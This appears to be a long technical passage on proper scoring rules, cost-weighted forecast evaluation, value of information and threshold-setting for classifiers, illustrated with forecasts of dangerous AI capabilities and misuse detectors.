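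The weights would hardly matter if forecasters were always right about the probabilities, because the true probability has the best expected value under every proper score. Elliott and colleagues show that, given enough data, a correctly specified statistical model produces the same forecasts whichever of these scores the analyst uses to fit it. Most models are wrong in some way, and then the choice of score determines where the errors fall and which decision-makers get the better forecasts.

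### Two forecasters and a 1% risk

Suppose the true probability that a new model has some dangerous capability is 1%. Forecaster A reports 0.01% and forecaster B reports 1%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0100 and 0.0099, a difference of about 0.0001. Their expected log losses are 0.092 and 0.056, a difference of about 0.036.

With R at 1,000, the alarm threshold is 0.1%. A reader who trusts A stays silent, at an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 false alarms, while one who trusts B raises the alarm, at an expected cost of 0.99. Following A costs about ten times as much, although A's Brier score is only 1% worse.

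The theorem explains why. A and B lead to different decisions only for readers with thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, and the Brier score gives those readers just under 1% of its total weight. Log loss gives them much more. Flores and colleagues point out that log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, so every tenfold range of R counts equally, and readers with R between 1,000 and 10,000 get as much weight as readers with R between 1 and 10.

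The Brier score puts B ahead of A, but by such a small margin that a trivial error elsewhere can reverse the order. Suppose the two forecasters assess 100 models, of which 90 have a true risk of 1% and 10 have a true risk of 50%. On the first 90 they behave as before. On the other ten, A correctly reports 50% and B reports 55%. B's slight exaggeration adds 0.025 to the expected total of B's Brier scores, while A's hundredfold underestimates add only 0.009 to A's. A therefore gets the better Brier score, although log loss puts B well ahead. At R = 1,000, B's exaggeration doesn't change any decision, and a reader who follows A has a total expected cost equal to that of 905 false alarms, against 94 for a reader who follows B.

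### What "asymmetric" scores emphasise

Buja and colleagues offer a family of scores with adjustable weights, based on the beta distribution:

ω(*c*) = *c*^(α − 1) × (1 − *c*)^(β − 1)

Setting both α and β to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant multiple, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. When both are positive, the weight is centred on a threshold of α/(α + β). Raising both in proportion concentrates the weight around that threshold, and in the limit all of it falls there.

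When α and β differ, the score is asymmetric, and it is tempting to assume that an asymmetric score with more weight on low thresholds will suit severe risks. The one called Beta(2,8), with α at 2 and β at 8, shows how wrong this can be. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, include it among five rewards for training language models, and describe it correctly as emphasising lower probabilities. But its centre is 2/10, or 20%, which is the alarm threshold for an R of only 4. The share of its weight on thresholds below 1% is

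1 − 0.99⁹ − 9 × 0.01 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.34%

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so 1% of its weight falls on thresholds below 1%. For any reader with a threshold below about 1.5%, Beta(2,8) is a worse choice than the Brier score because it puts less weight near that threshold.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use Beta(2,4) as their asymmetric option when scoring AI agents' estimates of whether they will complete a task. Only about 0.1% of its weight is on probabilities below 1%. Because the estimates are of success, a score focused on rare failures would need its weight close to 100%, but Beta(2,4) has less than a ten-millionth of its weight above 99%. That is not a problem for the paper, which uses Beta(2,4) only to check that its results hold under different scores, but the label "asymmetric" is not enough reason to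 use it for severe risks.

To centre a beta score on a threshold of 0.1%, β must be 999 times α. With α at 1 and β at 999, 63% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.1% and nearly all the rest is between 0.1% and 1%. The penalties still have simple formulas:

0.999 × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ if the danger is real

[1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰]/1,000 − *p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹ if it is not

A grader can also repair the multiplied Brier score by asking for an honest probability, converting it with the formula *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*), and then applying the multiplied penalty. The grader makes the adjustment that the forecaster would otherwise have made, so the forecaster now does best by reporting honestly. With *w* at 1,000, about 75% of this score's weight falls on probabilities below 0.1%, and about 99% falls on those below 1%.

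The table gives these scores for forecasters A and B. Each score is zero for a perfect forecast, so the last column shows how many times worse A looks than B.

| Score | Share of weight below 1% | A's expected score ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,8) | 0.34% | 1.001 |
| Brier | 1% | 1.01 |
| Log loss | Not defined (total weight is infinite) | 1.6 |
| Beta(1,999) | Over 99.9% | 9.1 |
| Multiplied Brier, converted by the grader | 99% | 9.2 |
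| Loss at the 0.1% threshold alone | 100% | 10.1 |

### Net benefit and the dispute over the Brier score

Medical statisticians have argued about this problem for years. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) consider a disease that is fatal if missed but curable with a fairly harmless treatment. One patient in five has it. One test has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%, and another has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. Doctors should want the more sensitive test, because a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. But if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%, the more specific test has the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better). It still scores better, by 0.117 to 0.139, when the forecasts are the actual probabilities of disease after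 each result.

The same problem arises with miscalibrated models. Assel and colleagues took a well-calibrated model and shifted its forecasts up or down. The version that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score (0.171) than one that underestimated it (0.154), even though overestimating is the safer error when the treatment is mild and the disease is deadly.

Their preferred measure is net benefit. At an alarm threshold *t*, with both counts divided by the total number of cases, it is

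Net benefit = hits − false alarms × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The multiplier *t*/(1 − *t*) equals 1/R, so net benefit counts hits and subtracts one hit for every R false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, where R is 19, the sensitive test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the specific test 0.098. Treating everyone without a test scores 0.158, so the specific test is worse than no test. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually alongside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one, which makes these comparisons easy to see.

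At R = 1,000, a misuse detector that produces 90 hits and 999 false alarms in 100,000 conversations has a net benefit of 90 − 0.999, or about 89 hits. Never raising an alarm scores 0, and flagging every conversation scores 100 − 99.9, or 0.1, so these two policies are almost equally bad.

Flores and colleagues show that net benefit equals the base rate minus *L*/(1 − *t*), where *L* is the decision loss at threshold *t*. On a given set of cases, net benefit therefore ranks forecasters exactly as the single-threshold loss does. Assel and colleagues note that net benefit is a proper score, so the dispute is about how to weight thresholds, not about whether to use proper scores. Their complaint is in effect that the Brier score gives most of its weight to thresholds at which no doctor would act. They accept that the Brier score can be useful early in a model's development, and they did not test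 versions of it with different weights.

For a decision with a known threshold, their case is convincing. But a single-threshold score depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast falls. With the threshold at 0.1%, reports of 0% and 0.09% get the same score, as do reports of 0.2% and 90%. Forecasters have no reason to lie, but also none to be precise, and their forecasts may be little use to a reader whose costs are different.

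### Scores for a range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues answer the complaint by averaging decision losses over only the plausible thresholds, from *a* to *b*. Write clip(*x*) for *x* moved to the nearer end of this range if it lies outside it. The average loss for one forecast is then

[(*y* − clip(*p*))² − (*y* − clip(*y*))²] / (2(*b* − *a*))

Their version leaves out the factor of 2, which doesn't change any rankings but matters to anyone who wants the result in units of cost. Clipping log loss in a similar way gives an average that is uniform over the log odds. When they reworked the examples of Assel and colleagues, the bounded Brier score gave rankings close to those of net benefit at a 5% threshold.

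They also tested the bounded scores on four models of breast cancer risk. American guidelines have recommended preventive treatment above a risk of 1.66% or 3%, and the medical literature often uses 2%. One model, which they had adjusted to work well around 2%, had a worse ordinary Brier score than its rivals (0.042 against 0.026, where lower is better). But it had the best bounded Brier score for thresholds between 1.66% and 3% (0.00055 against 0.00066), so a hospital that chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the best model for deciding on preventive treatment.

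Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit over the range instead. They argue that such an average has no clear meaning, because net benefit holds the value of a hit fixed even when patients disagree about how burdensome the treatment is. For severe AI risks, the objection makes little practical difference, because the two kinds of average differ by a factor of 1 − *c* at each threshold, and that factor is above 0.99 for thresholds below 1%.

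How the weight is spread within the range matters far more. If R is between 100 and 10,000, the thresholds run from about 0.01% to 1%. The bounded Brier score weights these thresholds evenly, so about 91% of its weight is above 0.1%, where R is between 100 and 1,000. On that score, forecaster A looks only twice as bad as forecaster B. Bounded log loss gives values of R from 100 to 1,000 the same total weight as values from 1,000 to 10,000, and A looks 4.7 times as bad as B.

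Even bounded log loss contains an assumption about costs. The two costs add up to 1 at every threshold, so at low thresholds a miss always costs nearly 1 and the cost of a false alarm varies. That suits a grader who knows how bad the catastrophe would be but not what a false alarm would cost. A grader in the opposite position should hold the cost of a false alarm fixed, by dividing each loss by *c*. The weight becomes 1/(*c*²(1 − *c*)), and the penalties within the range are

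1/*p* − 1/*b* if the danger is real

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)) if it is not

On this score, A looks about 22 times as bad as B. All three scores are proper and cover the same range of R, so graders must choose between them by deciding which cost they are unsure of. For AI catastrophes, the harm of a miss is usually less certain than the cost of a false alarm. That favours the last score, although its result depends heavily on the largest value of R in the range.

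Bounded scores are proper but not strictly proper, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge. A forecaster whose belief is outside the range can report any number on the same side of the range without penalty. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score or log loss solves this, because the sum of a proper score and a strictly proper one has its best expected value only when the forecaster reports their true belief.

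### Several alert levels

The usual ways of grading tiered weather warnings, such as yellow, orange and red, can encourage forecasters to hold back warnings. For its fire weather warnings, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology sets annual targets of detecting at least 70% of events and keeping false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) describe a case where, late in the year, detection is comfortably above target but there have been too many false alarms. The best way to meet both targets would then be to warn only when a fire danger is nearly certain. An AI developer that set annual targets for sensitivity and false alarms would create the same incentive.

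Taggart and colleagues instead decide in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, then add up the decision losses at each level. They tried this on two years of rainfall forecasts for New South Wales, treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. An automated system and the official forecasters had almost equal average penalties, but misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the forecasters'. Publishing only the total would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful finding.

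Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, extend the method to levels with different cost ratios. Their example is an invented river town:

| River height | What happens | R | Alarm threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 metres | A causeway floods | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Over 4 metres | The primary school closes | 3 | 25% | 3 |
| Over 6 metres | A third of the town is cut off | 4 | 20% | 10 |

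At each level, the penalty for a false alarm is the threshold probability and the penalty for a miss is 1 minus that probability, both multiplied by the level's weight. The warning score is the sum of these penalties. If a forecaster expects only the causeway to flood and the river passes 6 metres, the score is 3 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.8 = 10.25. If the forecaster gives all three heights probabilities above their thresholds and the river stays below 3 metres, the score is 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.25.

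The cost ratio sets the probability at which to act, while the weight reflects how much is at stake in getting that decision right. In the example, the weights come from asking the community. Taggart and colleagues suggest that a service unable to measure the stakes could make each level's weight inversely proportional to how often that level occurs, so that errors about rare, severe events are not outweighed by errors about common ones.

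A developer with several possible responses to one danger can calculate the weights directly. In the earlier example of testing a model, restricting access to it or withholding it, the potential loss was 10,000. The weight for each step up is the extra loss it prevents: 2,000 for testing, 3,000 for moving from testing to restriction, and 4,500 for moving from restriction to withholding. At a forecast of 0.1%, the developer restricts access but doesn't withhold the model, because the threshold for withholding is about 1.1%. If the danger proves real, the penalty is 4,500 × (1 − 0.0109), or about 4,451. Restriction also turns out 4,451 worse than withholding would have been (5,001 against 550, counting the cost of each response). The warning score therefore measures regret in the same units as the costs.

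### Asymmetric scores with other aims

Robert Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) introduced a family of asymmetric proper scores, but to account for differences in base rates rather than in the costs of errors. A forecaster who always reports the base rate has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 when that rate is 1% and 0.25 when it is 50%. The first score is about 25 times better, although neither forecast shows any skill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing Brier scores only on the same data, and against a baseline that always forecasts the base rate.

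Winkler built the comparison into the score. In his quadratic version, where higher is better, a report equal to the base rate *b* scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The formula is

[(*y* − *b*)² − (*y* − *p*)²] / T

where T is (1 − *b*)² if *p* is at least *b*, and *b*² if it is lower. Winkler applied the rule to rain and snow forecasts from the US National Weather Service, where base rates vary from place to place.

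The asymmetry in Winkler's scores comes from the base rate, not from the reader's costs, so the scores match those costs only by luck. A share 1 − *b* of the threshold weight is below the base rate. When *b* is 1%, 99% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%, which might seem to suit a reader with R at 1,000. But if the base rate were 30% and R the same, only about 0.2% of the weight would be below the reader's threshold of 0.1%. Winkler's scores measure how much a forecaster adds to the base rate, which is useful for comparing forecasters who worked on different problems.

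The "decision-aware" scores proposed in *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) are also designed for another purpose, which is to make every correct classification score better than every incorrect one. A classification is correct if the true outcome received the highest probability. With three possible outcomes, the Brier score can break this rule. A forecast of 51%, 49% and 0% scores 0.52 when the second outcome occurs, while some correct forecasts score a worse 0.65. Ahmadian derives the smallest extra penalty for wrong classifications that prevents this while keeping the score strictly proper. In tests on two datasets, larger penalties seemed to help select better models, but the effect was indistinguishable from noise.

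With just two outcomes, danger and no danger, the Brier score already satisfies Ahmadian's requirement, so the penalty doesn't help. The highest-probability rule amounts to an alarm threshold of 50%, so if the danger proves real, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both count as wrong classifications. But for a reader with R at 1,000, the 1% forecast was high enough to justify precautions, while the 0.01% forecast was falsely reassuring.

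### Which score to use

The choice depends mainly on how much the grader knows about the people who will act on the forecasts.

If one decision-maker will use the forecasts and R is known, the right measure is the loss at that decision-maker's threshold, or equivalently net benefit. If there are several fixed responses, the right measure is the warning score, with a threshold and a weight for each response. If R is known only to within a range, a bounded score is better. When that range covers more than about a factor of ten, the grader should avoid the bounded Brier score and choose between the other two bounded scores based on which cost is less certain. Adding a small amount of log loss keeps forecasters honest about probabilities outside the range.

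When forecasts are for publication and the readers' costs could be almost anything, log loss is the best default of the common scores. It gives substantial weight to people who fear misses a thousand times more than false alarms, and the grader doesn't have to guess who they are. But it gives equal weight to people with the opposite fear. Buja and colleagues warn that a model fitted with log loss can classify badly at both extremes because the fit is a compromise between them. The ordinary Brier score suits readers whose thresholds might be anywhere between 0 and 100%, which excludes nearly everyone concerned with catastrophe.

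Graders should choose the score and its weights before they see the forecasts. Different weights can put different forecasters first, and a grader who chooses afterwards can usually find a respectable score that favours a particular forecaster.

Anyone using log loss must also decide how to handle forecasts of 0%. One forecast of 0% for an event that then happens makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. This makes sense in that log loss gives weight to values of R without any upper limit, and a reader with an unlimited R would stay silent only at a forecast of zero. But people often write 0% when they mean "too small to bother with". If two forecasters each do this once for an event that happens, both averages are infinite and can't be used to compare them.

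The usual solution is to set a floor on forecasts. Turtel and colleagues treat every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which limits the penalty to 6.9. The score remains proper but gives no weight to thresholds below the floor. This hardly matters for ordinary news events, where more than a quarter of the questions in their data resolved "yes". But a reader with R at 10,000 should raise an alarm at 0.05% and not at 0.001%, and this floor makes the two forecasts score the same. The floor should therefore be well below the lowest threshold any reader is likely to use. If that threshold is 0.01%, a floor of 0.001% limits the penalty to 11.5, which is large enough to discourage careless forecasts of zero but small enough for a forecaster to recover from one.

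## What information is worth when misses are very costly

Scores compare existing forecasts, but a developer with a new model often has to decide first whether to act on what it believes now or pay for another test. The value of information is the expected decision loss of acting now minus the expected decision loss of acting after seeing the result.

Silence has an expected cost of *p*R and an alarm 1 − *p*, as before, so the better choice costs

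*h*(*p*) = the smaller of *p*R and 1 − *p*

A test result replaces the prior probability with an updated one. The value of the test is therefore *h* at the prior minus the average of *h* over the updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) gives the same formula in terms of utility, for any finite number of states and any set of actions.

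### A 90% accurate test that is worth nothing

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and R is 1,000. The alarm threshold is 1/1,001, or 0.0999%. Without a test, the expected loss is 10 from staying silent and 0.99 from raising the alarm, so the developer raises the alarm.

Suppose the developer can use a free test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 100,000 models like this one, 1,000 would have the capability, and the test would miss 100 of them. It would correctly clear 89,100 of the 99,000 harmless models. After a negative result, the risk is 100 in 89,200, or 0.112%, which is still above the threshold. After a positive result, it is 8.3%. The developer should raise the alarm either way, so the test is worth nothing.

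A developer who treated a negative result as an all-clear would do worse on average than one who never tested. The expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 from misses and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 from false alarms, for a total of 1.099, compared with 0.99 without testing.

By the earlier rule for when to act without testing, a negative result from a test with 90% specificity should change the decision only if the test's sensitivity is above about 91.1%. At 99% sensitivity, the expected cost falls to about 0.2 false alarms (0.1 from misses and 0.099 from false alarms), and the test is worth about 0.79 false alarms. Distinguishing 90% sensitivity from 92% takes hundreds of models known to be dangerous, so a developer may not know whether its test is worth anything.

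| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Risk after a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.112% | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 0.101% | 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 90.1% | 0.011% | 0.79 |
| 99% | 50% | 50.5% | 0.020% | 0.40 |

Without a test, the developer would raise the alarm, so a test is useful only if its result can be reassuring enough to justify not raising it. That depends mainly on how rarely the test misses a dangerous model, so accuracy does not show whether a test is worth running. The most accurate test in the table never flags a harmless model but is worth nothing, while a test that wrongly flags half of all harmless models is worth 0.40.

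The value of a test depends as much on the prior as on the test itself. As *p* increases, *h* rises in a straight line up to the threshold and then falls in a straight line. A test is therefore worth something only if its possible results put the probability on both sides of the threshold. Otherwise, the average of *h* is the same as before the test. If the prior were 0.1% instead of 1%, the test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be worth 0.80.

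The value of two tests together isn't the sum of their separate values, either. Suppose the developer runs that same test twice and stays silent only if both results are negative. If the errors are independent, the pair has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 81%, and is worth 0.70. An evaluator who valued each run alone would reject both. But two runs of similar questions on the same model will probably share many errors, in which case the second adds much less.

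### Comparing warnings with a fixed policy

A warning system that runs for years has to beat two policies that need no forecasts at all: always acting and never acting. Stephenson derives a condition for each. Translated into the cost ratio, with *s* as the base rate, both use the quantity

φ = (1 − *s*) / (*s*R)

Following the warnings has a lower expected loss than never acting if sensitivity/(1 − specificity) is greater than φ, and a lower expected loss than always acting if (1 − sensitivity)/specificity is less than φ.

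When the base rate is 1% and R is 1,000, φ is 0.099. A system with 90% sensitivity and specificity easily beats never acting, because 0.9/0.1 is 9, far above φ. But it loses to always acting, because 0.1/0.9 is 0.111, and that ratio would have to be below φ for the system to win. Always acting is the harder policy to beat when the base rate is above the alarm threshold, as it is here, and never acting is harder to beat when the base rate is below it.

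Meteorologists often report relative value, which is the reduction in expected loss from a warning system as a percentage of the reduction from perfect warnings. Both reductions are measured from the better of two fixed policies, always acting or never acting. Here that policy is always acting, which has an expected loss equal to 0.99 false alarms per case, and perfect warnings would reduce this to zero. A system with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a relative value of 80%. With both at 90%, relative value is −11% if people always act when warned and never act otherwise. A high relative value can describe a trivial reduction. At a base rate of 0.001%, never acting has an expected loss of only 0.01 false alarms per case, so a relative value of 80% would reduce it by only 0.008.

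Stephenson also concludes that, for vanishingly rare events, a worthwhile system must issue warnings much less often than the events occur. This assumes that sensitivity falls towards zero as events become more extreme, which is typical of weather forecasts but may not be true of misuse detectors. A detector that keeps a sensitivity of 90% when R is 1,000 can issue about 900 warnings for every real danger and still do better than never acting.

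### The value of information is an improvement in a score

The link between proper scores and decisions also holds for problems with more than two possible actions. A forecast can be scored by taking the action that would be best if the forecast were right, then measuring the loss from that action once the outcome is known. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that this loss is a proper score for almost any decision problem. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) also gives the converse, that every proper score is the loss from some decision problem, citing Savage's 1971 paper.

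When a calibrated forecaster reports *p*, the danger is real in a share *p* of cases, so the average charge is *h*(*p*), the lowest expected cost in that decision problem. Averaged over all the forecasts, the score is the average of *h*(*p*). Someone who always reports the base rate, *b*, scores *h*(*b*). The calibrated forecaster's expected improvement over the base rate is therefore

*h*(*b*) − average of *h*(*p*)

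This is exactly the value of the forecasts to someone who faces that decision and otherwise knows only the base rate.

The same subtraction works for any proper score. For the Brier score, *h*(*p*) is *p*(1 − *p*), and the improvement equals the variance of the forecasts. In the earlier example of 100 AI models, forecaster B, who gave 70% or 7.5%, improved on the constant forecast of 20% by 0.0625. For log loss, *h* is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the improvement is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which is how much the forecast reduces that uncertainty on average. Forecaster B's improvement in log loss is about 0.165.

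Morris DeGroot extended Shannon's measures of information to arbitrary decision problems in 1962. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, start with the measure instead. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem, and they characterise all valid measures.

If the forecasts aren't calibrated, the improvement in score measures only their value to someone who uses the stated probabilities without adjusting them. For example, Forecaster C's ranking was perfect, but its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's.

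A measure can be valid for some decision and still be unsuitable for this one. At a prior of 1%, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a mutual information of 0.017. A test with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity has only 0.006, yet at R = 1,000 it is worth 0.40 and the first test is worth nothing. Mutual information counts benefits to readers with every possible cost ratio, and the first test helps those whose R is between 11 and 891. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applied mutual information to experiments whose purpose was not to reach decisions. It suits that purpose well, but a developer considering whether to release a model needs to reach a decision.

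### When one source is better for everyone

Sometimes the cost ratio doesn't matter, because one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell worked out when this happens. QuantEcon's lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that it happens exactly when someone could produce the worse source's results by adding random noise to the better source's.

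A test with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity is better in this sense than one with 90% for both. Anyone with the better test can imitate the worse one by keeping each positive result with a probability of about 91% and changing each negative to a positive with a probability of about 1%. Nobody can therefore gain by having the worse test instead.

No such trick converts the 90% test into the one with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity, or the reverse. At a prior of 1%, the 90% test is worth more to readers whose R is between 11 and 440, and the more sensitive test is worth more to those whose R is between 440 and 4,950. Neither test is worth anything to readers whose R is below 11 or above 4,950. An evaluator who publishes results for many readers therefore has no neutral way to choose between the two tests.

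*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the informativeness gap between two forecasters as the largest advantage that one gives over the other in any decision, once decisions are scaled so that no action's payoff varies by more than 1 between outcomes. The measure also covers miscalibrated forecasters. In one of the paper's examples, a slightly miscalibrated forecaster who is nearly always right about rain is better for every decision than a calibrated one who always says 50%.

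The scaling makes the gap a poor guide to severe risks. When the loss from a miss is at most 1 and R is 1,000, the loss from a false alarm is only 0.001, so differences between forecasters at such low thresholds are tiny. The 90% test's largest advantage over the more sensitive test is 0.0138, while the more sensitive test's largest advantage is 0.0009. Someone choosing by the size of the gap would therefore pick the 90% test, even though it is worthless at R = 1,000.

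### The most accurate procedure can be the wrong one

The cost ratio can also affect how an organisation should run its forecasting. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models two experts who each give an opinion, receive new evidence and then give a final opinion. Each wants to be seen as able, and a less able expert can gain by sticking to a first opinion that the new evidence contradicts. The organiser decides whether one expert sees the other's first opinion before revising.

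If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best policy under Lukyanov's conditions is to tell an expert about some of the cases where her colleague agrees with her and none of the cases where he disagrees. When she hears nothing, she suspects that he disagreed and becomes more willing to change her mind. In one example, this policy leads to about three more correct decisions per thousand than always telling her whether he agreed.

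But when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the alarm threshold at 1/10, complete secrecy is better than this policy. At that threshold, the decision-maker raises the alarm unless both experts have said "no danger" twice. An expert who learns that her colleague agreed with her first "no danger" is more likely to repeat it, even when her own new evidence suggests danger. Four reports of "no danger" therefore become more common, whether or not the danger is real. This prevents some false alarms, but it also causes more misses, which do more harm overall because each counts nine times as much.

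Full disclosure and complete secrecy show the same reversal. Disclosure produces more correct decisions, but secrecy gives better results at a threshold of 1/10, so neither is better for everyone in Blackwell's sense. The differences are small and come from a theoretical model with particular parameters, and Lukyanov leaves open which policy is best at 1/10. Still, an organisation that tuned its procedures for accuracy could easily end up with the wrong policy.

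At R = 1,000, the choice between these policies would make no difference. The model starts from a 50% chance of danger, and its experts are fallible enough that even four reports of "no danger" leave a risk of about 5% or more. The decision-maker would raise the alarm whatever the experts reported, so their opinions would be worth nothing under any of the policies.

### When more information does harm

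Free information cannot make someone worse off on average if they minimise expected cost, interpret the information correctly and may ignore it, because they can still do whatever they would have done without it. De Lara's proof uses the shape of the value function. In terms of costs, the lowest achievable expected cost is a concave function of the probability, so spreading the probability out around its mean cannot raise the average cost.

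People who misinterpret information lose this guarantee. Xu (2026), in *One if by Land, Two if by Sea*, gives the example of a driver who sees a truck brake in the next lane. A car hidden behind the truck may be about to cut in. The chance of that is 15% overall, but 60% when the truck brakes. A driver who never noticed the truck would stay in lane, with an expected loss of zero. A driver who sees it brake, but still thinks the chance of a hidden car is 15%, takes the gap and has an expected loss of 0.02. A developer who treats a negative test as proof of safety makes a similar mistake.

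The guarantee can also fail when people cannot settle on a single probability. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a decision-maker who has several plausible probability models and judges each policy by its worst expected result among them. In his example, doing nothing yields 0, while acting yields 1 under one model and −1 under the other, so the cautious choice is to do nothing. If a rule obliges the decision-maker to act after one value of a signal and do nothing after the other, the worst expected result falls to −½, and the decision-maker is worse off for having the free signal. If the decision-maker may ignore the signal, the loss disappears.

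AI developers' safety policies can create obligations of this kind when they specify in advance what the developer must do after a given test result. That may still be wise, because a developer free to ignore test results may ignore the inconvenient ones. But under such a policy, adding another test may do harm.

Imprecise probabilities also make the value of a test imprecise. Iskandar analyses a treatment to reduce the side effects of chemotherapy. Perfect information would be worth £329 per patient under his reference assumptions, but between £84 and £514 across all the assumptions he considers admissible. If research were worthwhile only above £250 per patient, the single figure would justify it, but the range would not settle whether to do it. For the test with 90% sensitivity and specificity, priors between 0.1% and 1% give values between 0 and 0.80. A developer that cannot narrow its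 prior shouldn't quote either number alone.

Tests are rarely free, so we should subtract a test's cost from its value, as Iskandar does for studies. The test with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity is worth 0.79 times the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $10 million, the developer should pay up to $7.9 million for the test.

Delay can add more to the expected cost than the test itself. If the model stays in use during testing and the danger is real, some of the harm may happen before the result arrives. At a prior of 1% and R = 1,000, each 1% of the total harm that happens before the result adds 0.1 to the expected cost. The test stops being worthwhile if about 8% of the harm would happen by then. Restricting access during the test avoids most of this loss, but the developer should subtract the cost of the restriction from the test's value.

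### Choosing which questions to ask

Forecasters have limited time, so someone has to choose which questions they answer. A conditional tree can help with this choice. It links a distant outcome to questions that will resolve sooner, and gives the probability of the outcome under each possible answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has applied conditional trees to AI risk.

A large gap between those probabilities shows that forecasters would learn a lot about the outcome from an answer, but not that anyone would act differently because of it. To find out whether they would, the organiser needs the probability of each answer and the risk given each answer. The risks, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, should average to the current forecast. The organiser can then use *h* to calculate the question's value.

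Take two invented questions for a developer who puts a risk at 1% and has R at 1,000:

| Question | Answer | Probability of the answer | Risk given the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will models pass a harder biology test? | Yes | 17% | 5% |
| | No | 83% | 0.2% |
| Will DNA suppliers screen all orders? | Yes | 50% | 0.05% |
| | No | 50% | 1.95% |

The biology question has nearly twice as much mutual information with the danger. But both of its answers leave the risk above 0.1%, so the developer would raise the alarm regardless, and the question is worth nothing. If the answer to the screening question is that DNA suppliers screen all orders, the risk falls below the threshold and the developer doesn't need to raise the alarm. This avoids 0.5 false alarms half the time, so the screening question is worth about 0.25 false alarms.

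Another reader, who sets R at 100, could reasonably reverse that ranking, because the biology question is then worth about 0.66 and the screening question about 0.47. An organiser who serves several readers can convert their losses to a common unit and then add up a question's value to each of them.

A question can be worth more, even to one reader, when its answer affects several independent decisions. De Lara proves that information is always worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision. If the screening answer would affect both a release and an unrelated grant to a biosecurity laboratory, its total value is the sum of its values for the two. Adding options to a single decision doesn't reliably raise the question's value, and can make the question pointless if a new option is a cheap precaution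 that works well whatever the answer.

The answer also has to arrive in time to affect the decision. A question that resolves in 2030 is worth nothing to a developer that must make an irreversible decision next month, however much the answer would reveal about the risk. A forecast of the answer may still help, but only if it could move the estimated risk across the decision threshold before the deadline.

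## Training a classifier: weight the errors or move the threshold

A developer building a misuse detector can allow for the cost ratio during training or afterwards, when setting the alarm threshold.

With class weighting, the developer

1. multiplies the training penalty for errors on dangerous cases by R,
2. trains the model to minimise this weighted loss, and
3. raises the alarm when the model's output is above 50%.

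With threshold adjustment, the developer

1. trains on log loss or another proper score, without weights,
2. checks on cases held out of training that the probabilities near *t* are calibrated, and corrects them if they aren't, and
3. raises the alarm when the probability is above *t* = 1/(1 + R).

If R is 1,000, the weighted detector acts at 50% and the unweighted one at about 0.1%.

### Why the two should agree

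In theory, weighting the errors flags exactly the same cases as moving the threshold, because a model trained with a weight of R does best to report R times the odds it otherwise would, just as a human forecaster does.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general rule. Suppose a learning method produces classifiers that act at a probability of *p*₀, and the developer wants them to act at *p*\* instead. The developer should multiply the number of harmless training cases, or their weight, by

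[*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀]

When *p*₀ is 50% and *p*\* is *t*, this equals 1/R. Dividing the weight of harmless cases by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying the weight of dangerous cases by 1,000.

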